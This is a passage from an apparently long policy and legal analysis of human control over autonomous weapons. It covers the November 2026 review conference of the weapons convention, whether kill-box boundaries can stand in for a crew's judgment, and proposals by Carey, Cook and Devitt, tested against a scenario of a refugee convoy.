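| Expert group's draft (December 2025) | Types of targets, duration, area, number of engagements; a defined perimeter and military objects only | States and the people responsible for using the weapon | No; a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism could suffice |
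| Expert group's report (September 2026) | Uses that cannot comply with the law of war; delegates' accounts do not confirm limits on duration or area | States and the people responsible for using the weapon | Control and human judgment required, but control may be indirect |

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention hold a review conference every five years. The latest opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Before it began, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out three campaigning organisations' call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. By then, 76 states had expressed support for negotiations. Seventy of them were among the Convention's 128 parties, so a vote might have approved negotiations even without consensus.

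At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria had warned that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. South Africa also wanted negotiations. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat its discussions.

Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for complying with the law of war, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Under this approach, one state could require an operator to watch every weapon while another relied on coordinates and a timer.

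The United States asked for more time, probably several years, and for smaller groups to work on legal and technical questions. It proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. More broadly, it argues that no fixed standard of human control can suit every weapon, mission and threat. That is a reasonable argument against a universal limit in square kilometres, but it is much weaker against requiring each commander to set some limit, which the Pentagon's own directive already assumes.

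The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The result could still be a binding protocol, or it could be recommendations that governments are free to ignore.

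The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. The Red Cross also pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

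With that much support, states could try to write a treaty in a forum that does not require consensus. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa wants negotiations but also opposes moving to another forum, because it fears deeper divisions. A treaty made without the United States and Russia could set stricter limits on area and duration, but it would not bind either country.

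## Does the kill box show that a boundary is enough?

Israel's delegate told the treaty talks that people can exercise judgment when they set a weapon's parameters and decide to activate it. The kill box looks like a precedent for this. Since 1991, commanders have opened areas to attack without approving each target, and armed forces do not regard the resulting strikes as out of control. If a boundary was enough for those strikes, it ought to be enough for a weapon that picks its own targets. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

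1. In an open kill box, no commander approves each target.
2. Strikes in the kill box are nevertheless under human control.
3. They are under human control because of the boundary, and not because of the attacker's judgment inside it.
4. Armed forces can hold an autonomous weapon to the same boundary.
5. Therefore an autonomous weapon inside the boundary is also under human control.

"Boundary" here covers the area, the hours and the permitted kinds of target. The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "because of the boundary" means that the boundary alone would have been enough.

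### Approval, control and closing the box

The commander of an open kill box does not approve individual targets. The aircrew decides on each one, or an air headquarters does if it has kept the authority to release weapons. In 1991, the killer scouts studied the Iraqi revetments through binoculars before they sent other aircraft to bomb them.

Whether such strikes are under human control depends on the standard applied. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, started from two claims in a paper for the treaty talks (Article 36, 2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really have control either.

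By that standard, some past strikes in kill boxes were doubtful, such as those in 1991 when crews used radar to bomb vehicles through cloud. A critic can reply that control over those strikes was weak. If so, the history shows only that armed forces have tolerated weak control, which is a poor reason to accept more of it.

Holding a weapon to the same boundary is partly an engineering problem, which jamming makes harder, and partly a communication problem. If troops have to enter a valley at three o'clock, the staff closes the kill box and tells the crews by radio. A munition with no radio link, launched at half past two while the box was still open and with its timer set for four, cannot receive that message and will keep searching the valley after the troops arrive.

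The staff could avoid this problem by using shorter timers. If they launched a new munition every 20 minutes for the four hours that the box is open, each with a 20-minute timer, they would have to decide 12 times whether to launch, and no munition would search for more than 20 minutes after their last decision. This is a sensible way to use such a weapon, but it works by adding human decisions.

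### Taking away the crew's judgment

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the boundary, rather than the attacker's judgment, puts the strikes under human control. One way to test this is to remove each in turn and see how much human control remains.

The boundary of a kill box is not enough for human control if no one judges the targets inside it. If a commander opens a kill box over a valley from noon until four and tells the crews to bomb every vehicle they find, the crews will break the law of war and go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff's warning against indiscriminate fire, even if they stay within the set area and hours. Similar things have happened in real zones. Tiger Force soldiers shot farmers in a free-fire zone in the Song Ve valley, and soldiers who served in the Netzarim corridor have described shootings in a zone their commanders had there.

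Without the kill box, a crew can still exercise the same judgment. If it finds a truck on the near side of the coordination line, it has to call the land commander before attacking. It still studies the truck, checks the road for other traffic and decides whether the target is lawful. The strike takes longer but is no less controlled. The kill box would only have given the crew clearance in advance, which was never meant to show what the truck was.

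A defender of autonomous weapons can object that nobody proposes a munition that attacks every vehicle, and that the weapon would have a target profile people had written and tested. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog whose contributors do not speak for the organisation, puts this view well. It argues that whoever launches such a weapon still relies on a human decision, and that the choice is between a decision someone makes "live" during the attack and a decision process that people specified earlier and encoded in software.

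This is the defender's best answer, and the defender is right that the machine did not invent its instructions. But the argument has changed, because control now comes from the boundary together with the profile and the people who tested it. The kill box is no precedent for that combination, since crews in kill boxes have never worked from a profile alone. The defender has to show that the profile can replace enough of what the crew does.

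Some of that work is difficult to put into a profile. *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36 (Brehm 2019), lists people whom attackers must safeguard: those in the enemy's power, those who are defenceless because they are unconscious, shipwrecked, wounded or sick, and those who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A crew that sees soldiers climb out of a truck and raise their hands can break off the attack, but a munition that recognises trucks by their shape would still dive on the truck. A crew can also notice that something is odd without knowing what, and ask for advice.

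Crews often judge badly, as the pilots did at Nasiriyah, and a well-made weapon might hit the wrong vehicle less often than they do. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building after somebody has launched a weapon at it. For most of history the weapon would have hit the building, and people would have accepted the death as terrible but not immoral. A weapon that could detect the child and abort would save a life that no human decision could save by then. Devitt asks whether such a weapon would still be under meaningful human control and leaves the question open.

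The example shows that a weapon can be safer without giving the commander more control. A munition that recognised buses and turned away from them would protect passengers better than artillery does. That would be a good reason to build it, and perhaps to prefer it to artillery, but the reason does not depend on the kill box or on the commander's control over the strike.

The law does not settle whether the boundary or the crew matters more. In *Minimum levels of human intervention*, McFarland points out that the law contains very little on how people must control their weapons, so lawyers have to infer the limits from general rules. He adds that the law was written on the assumption that people would fill certain roles, and that autonomous control displaces them from those roles. In a kill box, the crew fills the most important of these roles.

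### Targets that nobody sees

Crews and soldiers attack many targets without seeing them. An artillery battery may be 20 kilometres from the place it shells. A missile that homes in on a radar may reach it long after the pilot has turned back. If armed forces consider these attacks controlled, control evidently does not require the attacker to see the target, and the crew's view of the truck seems less important.

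With artillery fire and missiles aimed at radars, somebody does judge a particular target. An observer sees a mortar firing from behind a wall and reports the position, and an officer decides to shell it. Someone who later asks why the shells fell there can be told about that mortar. A missile crew fires after picking up signals from a particular radar. If a loitering munition strikes a truck, the commander can explain why the staff sent it to look for military trucks in that valley, but can explain why it hit that truck only by saying that the munition's sensor readings matched the target profile.

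Gunners can also fire artillery without anyone having chosen a particular target. When gunners in Vietnam shelled free-fire zones to harass anyone moving there, they had only a boundary and an official's approval. Artillery is therefore a precedent for hitting unseen targets that somebody has chosen, but not for firing into an area just because firing there is allowed.

The anti-radiation missile is a harder case for critics. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use variations of a broad definition of autonomous weapons, which covers these missiles and many loitering munitions. By that definition, armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, and a critic who wants to ban all of them must explain what was wrong with these missiles. But the reasons for tolerating a missile like the American HARM have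 little to do with boundaries. Its flight is short, pilots normally have a known radar in mind, and few civilian objects emit signals like those of a missile battery's radar.

Flight time matters because the judgment behind a strike goes out of date while the weapon is in the air. Devitt compares a weapon's user to an archer. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but after the release, the arrow's energy and the wind determine where it lands. On this account, control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what could change in the meantime.

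To get a rough idea of the difference, suppose that civilian vehicles reach a spot on a road at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of the decision is 1 − e^(−t/30).

| Delay between the judgment and the strike | Chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 minute (a shell in flight) | 3% |
| 4.5 minutes (HARM) | 14% |
| 11 minutes (a shell fired on a report 10 minutes old) | 31% |
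| 150 minutes (a drone that can circle as long as Harpy) | 99% |

The rate is invented, and a vehicle that arrives may drive on before the strike. A drone with a good camera might also notice the vehicle. Still, the table shows that artillery firing on an old report can be worse than a missile that chooses the exact point of impact by itself. The fact that somebody judged the place is a good defence only if the judgment is recent or the place is unlikely to change.

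### Five attackers in the same kill box

Because these attackers usually work in different places and under different rules, it is hard to tell how much of the control comes from the boundary. The comparison is cleaner if the box stays the same and only the attacker changes. The box could be, for example, a purple kill box over the valley road, open from noon until four for attacks on military vehicles and air-defence radars, with a no-fire area around the village.

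In the table, the critics' column applies Article 36's reasoning to that box, and the defenders' column applies the view that control lies in a process people specify beforehand.

| What selects the target | What a person last judged | Where critics think control is lost | Where defenders think control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot with a camera | This truck, seconds before release | Nowhere, unless the pilot merely confirms what a computer recommends | Nowhere |
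| Artillery firing at a reported position | This place, when the observer reported it | When the report is too old to describe the place | When the report is too old to describe the place |
| A missile homing on a radar | This radar, at launch | At launch, if the crew fires without a particular radar in mind | In flight, if the missile can switch to a signal that the crew did not intend |
| A loitering munition with a target profile | The kind of vehicle, the area and the hours | At launch, if the commander cannot assess what the munition is likely to attack | In flight, if the munition does something that its users could not anticipate |
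| A group of such munitions | The same, and how many to send | At launch, and again when the munitions share out the targets | In flight, if nobody has tested how the munitions behave together |

The two sides disagree about the loitering munition. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes how such a weapon works. Sensors collect data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force, with no human engagement between these steps. Brehm concludes that the sensors and the target profile, rather than the people who decide on the attack, set the particular time and place at which force is applied. A critic therefore places the loss of control at launch, when nobody knows which truck the munition will hit. On this view, the later strike carries out a decision that was too vague when it was made.

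A defender replies that the commander knew everything that mattered, because any military truck in the valley that afternoon was a lawful target and it made no difference which one the munition hit. This argument is persuasive when the box contains only a tank company. It is much weaker when the box contains a road with buses on it, where the commander would need to know which truck the munition would hit, or at least where that truck would be.

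In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) sides with the defenders, but conditionally. Roorda concludes that in many situations armed forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like those in NATO's doctrine and that people decide when and how to use the weapon given the conditions at the time. A commander who launches a munition at noon, knowing the conditions then, may still meet the second requirement at 12:15 but no longer meet it by 3:00, because the conditions may have changed.

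A radio link that lets an operator override a weapon may not settle the disagreement. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two weapons for which a person frames the selection of targets and the weapon picks the specific one. Nobody can override Weapon A after that. The operator of Weapon B can, but has very little time. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether Weapon B should count as under human control. An operator who gets five seconds of video from one munition might notice a bus, but may do little more than watch if six munitions send pictures at once. Firlej and Taeihagh also found that the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which has since been revised, gave operators no specific guidance on how to use an override.

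In a group of munitions, it can be hard to tell which object is the autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2024) explains that one system may consist of parts spread over a wide area. An armed drone is not part of an autonomous weapon when it strikes a target under an operator's control, but it becomes part of one when it strikes on instructions from a separate computer and sensor. In the valley, one munition might find a truck and another, several kilometres away, attack it. Inspecting the second munition alone would not reveal the step at which control was lost.

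Defenders can fairly argue that using six munitions is no different in kind from using one, provided that the commander chose the number. But in the error model for search munitions, sharing an area among several munitions can double the expected number of mistakes, even though each one works as designed. If the munitions also exchange messages about targets, one munition's mistake may send the others to the wrong place. Tests of single munitions would not reveal this.

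The coordinates and hours are identical in all five rows. If they were enough for control, all five attackers would be equally well controlled, which neither side believes. Critics ask what somebody knew about the target, while defenders ask whether the users could anticipate the weapon's behaviour. Either answer may depend partly on the size of the box, but neither side can answer its question from the boundary alone.

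### What counts as one attack

The law of war requires people to make certain judgments about each attack, so it matters what counts as one attack. A drone that circles over the valley for four hours and fires four missiles might be carrying out one attack or four. If it is one, the commander can judge it at noon. If it is four, someone has to judge the other three during the afternoon, or the drone will have moved from one attack to the next on its own.

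In its 2016 paper *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but argues that the law cannot work unless the attack is limited in space, time or concept. Armed forces plan at several levels, from a single engagement to a whole campaign. If people made legal judgments only at the highest level, they could approve a large operation for its expected results even if it contained many actions that were unlawful by themselves.

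The drone shows how this could happen. Its first three missiles destroy guns in open fields. The fourth destroys an empty army truck as a full bus draws alongside. An officer who assessed the fourth strike separately, knowing about the bus, would have to forbid it. If the whole afternoon is one attack, the officer assesses it at noon and weighs the chance of hitting a bus somewhere against all the guns and trucks the drone may destroy. The attack can then look acceptable overall even though one of its strikes is not.

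Article 36 therefore wants a person to make a new judgment before a machine proceeds from one attack to the next, and to be able to act on that judgment in time. It fears that autonomous weapons will gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" until one decision covers what would now require many. National reviews of new weapons would not prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying the broader meaning.

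In earlier remarks, Article 36 (2015) named four things that reduce a user's control over the effects of such a weapon:

- It operates for longer.
- It operates over a wider area.
- It uses broader indicators to recognise its targets.
- It operates among more people and objects that match those indicators.

These are close to the quantities in the error model, so the organisation's legal argument also has a practical basis and does not depend on any theory of human dignity or machine morality.

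Article 36 gives no maximum in kilometres or minutes, but holds that an attack has to be small enough for the commander to gather and assess the information needed for a decision. The 2016 paper adds that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land, so areas can be compared by size only when they are equally complex. By this test, the Brimstone salvo in Libya was plausibly one attack, because NATO had already found the group of vehicles and the missiles struck within a short time. Four missiles spread over an afternoon are harder to treat as one attack, because each finds its target in circumstances that nobody has assessed.

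There are reasons to resist a narrow definition. When Britain, Germany and several other states joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. A commander may therefore assess the advantage of a diversionary bombardment together with that of the landing it supports. The organisation Article 36 also concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons. Its position is partly an interpretation of the law and partly a proposal to prevent an interpretation it considers dangerous.

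On the other hand, the Protocol bans treating separate military objectives in a town as one target, which shows that its drafters saw the danger of merging targets and did not leave the size of an attack entirely to the attacker. However, the ban would not always apply on a valley road.

The kill box offers little support for treating the whole afternoon as one attack. A commander who opens a box has not yet attacked anything, and an attack might never follow. Each crew that arrives may attack several vehicles, deciding separately each time. Similarly, a ground commander makes one decision when ordering a battalion to take a village, and then hundreds of soldiers judge whether to shoot.

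A defender of autonomous weapons can count each of the drone's strikes as an attack, but then nobody has judged the individual attacks, as a crew would have. If the defender counts all the strikes together as one attack, somebody may have judged it at launch, but the kill box is then no precedent, because strikes in a kill box never formed a single attack. The problem is largely absent when the drone searches briefly for one vehicle. A limit on the number of strikes before somebody authorises the weapon again, which Norway wanted the treaty text to keep, would also largely avoid it.

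### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, offers the most serious challenge to the idea that the attacker's judgment is what counts. She took part in military courses and exercises and interviewed or talked with more than 50 people who work on targeting. She concluded that the debate about autonomous weapons pays too much attention to the person who fires.

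*Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post on the Red Cross's blog, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The bombs use satellite signals to steer to coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation on weapons. Headquarters has already approved the target.

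In the air, the pilot's main task is to reach the area from which the bombs can hit the compound. The weather hides the target, and the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier checks. The computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any point.

Ekelhof sees "distributed control" in this case, because other people had chosen the objectives, developed the target, estimated the harm and set restrictions. A strict reader of Article 36's remark about the fire button might conclude that nobody was in control, but she thinks the question should be whether the military organisation as a whole can control the critical decisions.

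*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) follows those decisions through the six phases of NATO's targeting process, from the commander's objectives to the assessment after a strike. Analysts study how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another. Others check whether the intelligence on each target is correct, then whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. A board of advisers and representatives from the different forces discusses the target before the commander approves it. People have made most of the decisions about what to hit before anyone fires a weapon.

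Some practitioners estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, software that selects which images an analyst sees may influence the choice of targets more than software in a weapon does. A treaty that regulated only the moment of attack would not cover the analyst's software.

Others have reached similar conclusions. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found from recent battlefield experience that control over the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It recommends a wider set of safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, and raises questions about the designers and the planner who had authorised autonomous strikes in remote areas. That planner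 made the same kind of decision as a commander who opens a kill box.

The earlier decisions in the F-16 example concerned a specific compound, so control could lie in them even if the pilot did not have to judge the target. Drawing a boundary is also an earlier decision, but nobody at headquarters had heard of the truck in the kill box. When the crew arrives, it still has to identify the truck, check that an attack would be legal and estimate the civilian harm. If a munition replaces the crew, nobody does this for that truck.

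Ekelhof recognises part of this limit. She maintains that her account largely applies to dynamic targeting too, but she sets aside the distinct problems that autonomous technology raises there and leaves out self-defence. In her blog post, she accepts that a pilot's part in ensuring compliance with the law "may be very different" when the target is not planned. She also describes pilots on such missions who know neither the type of target nor the context, so someone other than the crew may be making the judgements.

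The limit would matter most in a large war. Ekelhof reports that NATO has repeatedly overestimated how many targets it could prepare, and that it ran short of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting a campaign. Forces would then react mainly to unexpected targets. Commanders open kill boxes for these conditions, when the long process behind the F-16's target is no longer available.

A second objection is that knowledge about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings must at some point "coalesce" into an informed judgment. Moyes argued this two years before Ekelhof's articles, while accepting that the knowledge might come from many people and machines. In the F-16 example, the knowledge comes together when the commander approves the compound. With a munition in the valley, this could happen at launch, if the search is short enough and the area small enough for an officer to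 know what is there.

Moyes and Ekelhof are therefore closer than they first appear. A later co-author of Moyes's, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, denies that his early arguments required anyone to physically control the weapon, and regards human control as all the structures that people create to manage a war. Moyes and Ekelhof can both accept a weapon that nobody steers, but they differ over whether many partial judgments add up to control when no single person has put them together.

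The loss of the Tornado in 2003 supports Moyes on this point. The people who wrote Patriot's missile criteria, planned the return routes and handled the identification codes each had some control, but none of them foresaw how their work would combine.

Ekelhof concedes that autonomous technology may shift responsibility along the chain and leave nobody accountable if armed forces introduce it carelessly. In another version of the earlier example, buses evacuate a town through the valley with a munition overhead. An intelligence officer has just learned about the buses but has no authority over the munition. The commander who approved the area has that authority but does not know about them. The launch crew has no radio link to the munition, and the engineer who wrote the target profile is at home, so none of these people can protect the buses, even though they may all have done their jobs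 properly.

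## Proposals to tie machine autonomy to map cells

In an August 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, judge the risk in each, and limit how much a weapon may decide for itself there. He wants them to put some of what they know on the map before launch, because an intelligence officer who knows about a bus convoy cannot protect it if that knowledge never reaches the weapon. Carey, who is president of the American Society for AI and leads its work on rules for AI, writes as an advocate and reports no test of the scheme.

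### Carey's autonomy ceilings

Carey argues that human approval of every attack requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator who is free to pay attention. In Ukraine, operators report that attacks come too fast for them to review meaningfully, even when jamming has not cut the link. He thinks that someone who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only formally endorsing the machine's choice. He would therefore attach responsibility to decisions that commanders can make at human speed and with adequate information.

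One of these is the choice of program, which covers the kinds of target a weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how much it decides alone. Aegis captains already choose among programs in this way. But a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight, and a commander without a link cannot change its program on the way. Using the most cautious program throughout would give up most of the benefit of autonomy. Carey therefore ties the program to the map:

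1. Each system receives a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out each program.
2. The commander classifies every cell by risk. A cell with no civilians or friendly forces is low-risk, while one with a hospital is not.
3. The commander sets a ceiling on autonomy for each cell. In the low-risk cell, a suitably rated weapon may attack a defined class of target on its own. In the hospital cell, only weapons with a higher rating may do so, and the rest need direct human control.
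4. The commander opens the cell for a limited time. The staff loads the boundaries and times before launch, and the weapon changes program when it crosses a line or its clock reaches a set time.
5. When the time runs out, the weapon drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation.

A military staff could keep a kill box open to aircrews all afternoon while letting autonomous drones attack in only three of its cells, for half an hour each. These limits would not require sending the drones a message during the flight.

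Carey claims that every boundary would then have "an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry". After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly, whether the weapon had earned its rating and whether the designation suited the operation. This would improve on the zone that soldiers described at Netzarim, which was not on any map and moved overnight.

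He presents the scheme as an extension of kill boxes and no-fire areas. But a commander who classifies a cell as low-risk also vouches that it contains no civilians, unlike one who opens a kill box.

The scheme could also recreate the overload that Carey wants to avoid. At Ukraine's latitude, the smallest cell in the present US grid covers about 57 square kilometres, so a belt 100 kilometres long and 50 deep would contain about 87 cells. Reviewing each one every two hours would take more than 1,000 decisions a day, or one about every 83 seconds. Commanders could reduce this load by leaving most cells closed and dividing the rest among several officers. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome maps drafted by machines as long as people make the final decisions. But an officer who has to approve a machine's map in a hurry is in much the same position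 as an operator approving its targets.

Carey does not define the most restrictive mode. It would reliably protect people only if every attack required human approval, so a weapon whose communications were jammed could not attack at all. Some military planners still want to keep that approval. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes American efforts, including a programme for drones that accompany crewed fighters, to increase autonomy in sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force.

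### Time, geography and discernment

Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, looked for a test that reviewers could apply to any weapon, both during development and before deployment. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, an Air University paper, proposes that they judge human control by three factors:

- **Time:** the longest possible gap between the moment people lose the ability to abort or divert the weapon and its last chance to strike.
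- **Geography:** the size of the area and what it contains. Open sea or uninhabited desert scores better than a few city blocks.
- **Discernment:** how well the weapon judges the target and the circumstances. An antipersonnel mine scores very low. A drone that seeks one particular target, and strikes only if the expected civilian harm is within set limits, scores high.

A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest. An air-to-air missile does well on all three because it pursues a designated target through combat airspace for only a few minutes. Antipersonnel mines are likely to fail this test unless soldiers lay them where there are no civilians, and remove them when the conflict ends or civilians begin to enter. For a planned American vessel that could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact, Cook suggests regular check-ins with an operator, a smaller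 patrol area or narrower targeting settings.

Cook defines control as the ability to abort or divert an attack, so the period without control begins when that ability is lost, which may be at launch or later. Reviewers who expect jamming from launch should count the whole flight as part of that period.

Cook rejects stricter tests that demand full awareness of the target area, because armies have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. He admits that his test leaves many cases unclear, since it has no fixed weights or threshold, but notes that lawyers already make similar judgments about proportionality.

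The greater difficulty is that a weapon that is poor at telling civilians from targets can still pass an assessment if the area is empty. This is reasonable in the deep sea, which usually stays empty of civilians. On land, people may arrive within minutes, and the area then no longer makes up for the weapon's weakness.

### Instructions written before launch

Commanders could also write down what a weapon should do if circumstances change. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" that would govern an autonomous system while people cannot intervene. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide.

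The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists by running the mission in simulation. They would slow down fast events, such as a cyber attack, and speed up long patrols, so that people could consider each decision at their own pace. The directive would list the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions in which commanders may use it, its legal limits, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for which functions and what the machine must record.

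During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor readings with the directive's baseline and scenarios, then carry out the actions the commander had authorised. It would send its record to the commander when the link returned.

Devitt holds that commanders can bear moral responsibility only if they decide freely, know the relevant facts and are capable of the task. A commander whose staff withheld a report of refugees would not meet this standard, even if the commander had signed the directive. She also suggests that senior commanders should understand the directives used under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deployment.

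Devitt cites evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to affect important outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and few people can plan for every complication. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict what they do and the machines cannot change their minds. But a medical directive guides relatives and doctors, who can see that the patient's condition has changed, while an unattended weapon has nobody in that role. The commander also accepts risks on behalf of people on the road who have not agreed to them, whereas a patient accepts risks to their own body. Devitt offers the directive as a method and leaves its legal requirements and operational limits to be worked out for each use.

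*Meaningful Human Command*, a later chapter by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) with the same main title, also prefers command to control. It argues that demanding control assumes people will manage machines in detail. Its model is mission command, in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and subordinates decide how to do it. This works partly because subordinates understand the purpose. A lieutenant sent to stop supply trucks, for example, would not need a new order to spare a column of refugees. But the chapter concludes that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

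### A convoy in an empty cell

Suppose the enemy moves supplies along a road through a cell nine kilometres long and eight wide. A surveillance flight at 11:30 finds no civilians there. At noon the commander opens the cell for two hours, and the staff sends in a loitering munition with a target profile for military trucks. When the munition arrives, jamming cuts its link.

At 12:20 a convoy of displaced people enters the cell in cars, tractors and old army lorries. At 15 kilometres an hour, the convoy will take 36 minutes to cross and will leave the cell at 12:56, more than an hour before it closes.

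Under Carey's scheme, the commander could give a suitably rated munition full authority in the cell at noon. The convoy's arrival would not change that authority, because the munition would not have crossed a boundary and its time would not have run out. To change it, someone would have to reclassify the cell and load the new designation.

Cook's reviewers would have to assess a weapon with limited discernment that nobody could abort for two hours, in an area whose main advantage was that it seemed empty. They could reasonably reject it before launch because families might use the road. If they accepted it, Cook's approach to mines suggests that the staff should remove the munition once the convoy arrives, but the staff cannot recall it.

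The result under Devitt's proposal would depend on whether the planners had anticipated refugees. They might have programmed the munition to hold fire if it detected many more vehicles than the baseline, but an enemy supply column would also increase traffic. Unless the sensor can distinguish families in old army lorries from troops in new ones, the convoy may look exactly like the target the staff sent the munition to find.

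People could notice the convoy more easily. An aid organisation may have arranged the journey, or a soldier at a checkpoint may have counted the vehicles. If the organisation telephones the headquarters at 12:22, the commander can close the cell on the map at once, which stops further launches and warns aircrews. But the munition already in flight still carries the noon designation. The staff could try to reach it through a relay aircraft, ask the convoy to turn back or have the munition shot down. If all of these fail, the cell stays open for the munition until its clock reaches two.

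Cook's regular check-ins would help if the munition could fly clear of the jamming. If it had to report every half hour, it could receive the cancellation by 12:30, after the convoy had been exposed for 10 minutes instead of 36. At 200 kilometres an hour, it would spend six minutes of each half hour flying 10 kilometres out of the jammed area and back. A half-hour expiry would protect the convoy equally well without any communications link, but would require more launches.

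If the munition destroyed two lorries full of families at 12:25, investigators would use Carey's record to identify the commander who opened the cell. They might find that the 11:30 survey was careful, the weapon's certification honest and the military need real. Each of Carey's questions could then have a satisfactory answer. The system of responsibility would not necessarily have failed, because a civilian death does not always mean that somebody broke the law. But investigators should also ask why the commander chose two hours. If people had been fleeing a nearby town all morning, the commander's choice was careless.

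Devitt's directive would name the commander who signed it and separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Cook's test does not assign responsibility for a particular attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would tie each AI system, including autonomous weapons, to at least one identified legal person, and a "legal kill switch" to withdraw a system's authority. Registration would help investigators find someone to question, but a switch used at 12:22 would protect the convoy only if the signal reached the weapon.

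### Five conditions for control by boundary

The convoy case and the earlier failures of kill boxes suggest five conditions that a boundary must meet to express a human judgment. The list is a synthesis that none of these writers sets out in this form, and no government has adopted it.

| Condition | What it would have required for the convoy | Does kill box procedure meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current knowledge of what is inside | A watch on the road after noon, and news of people leaving the town | Partly. Staffs track friendly troops, but the crew has to look for civilians |
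| A duration matched to how fast the contents change | A much shorter opening on a road that refugees might use | Partly. A box has set times or opens on order, but no rule ties its duration to civilian movement |
| A reliable target profile | A sensor that could distinguish the convoy from military trucks | No. The box has no profile, and the crew identifies each target |
| A way to cancel, or a short expiry | A working link, a check-in or an expiry soon after 12:20 | Yes, as long as the message reaches the crew |
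| A named person responsible | The officer who opened the cell and chose two hours | Mostly. The map label names a headquarters, and staff may approve the box on the commander's behalf |

Existing procedure thus comes closest to meeting the conditions on cancellation and responsibility. If an autonomous weapon replaces the crew, the staff needs another source of current knowledge and identification. In the convoy case, a crew with a clear view would probably have noticed the tractors, held its fire and warned the headquarters.

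A sensor can report high confidence even when its profile is unreliable. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that is 95 percent confident it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the object fits the robot's model, and in fog the robot might take every vehicle for a truck. Commanders therefore need test results from conditions like those in the cell, including how often the weapon attacks civilian vehicles.

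The five conditions leave out the number of munitions, although the Red Cross (2026) still wants limits on the scale of use.

The random-arrival formula for delayed strikes can also help a staff choose how long to open a cell. If groups of civilians enter once every *T* hours on average, an opening of *w* hours keeps the chance of an arrival below 10 percent only if:

w < 0.105 × T

At a 10 percent threshold, which is only an example, a cell could open for two hours only if the average gap between groups were at least 19 hours. On a road with one group every half hour, it could open for about three minutes. Displaced people also do not arrive at random. The offensive that leads a commander to open a cell may drive people from their homes the same morning, so the previous week's traffic may be a poor guide.
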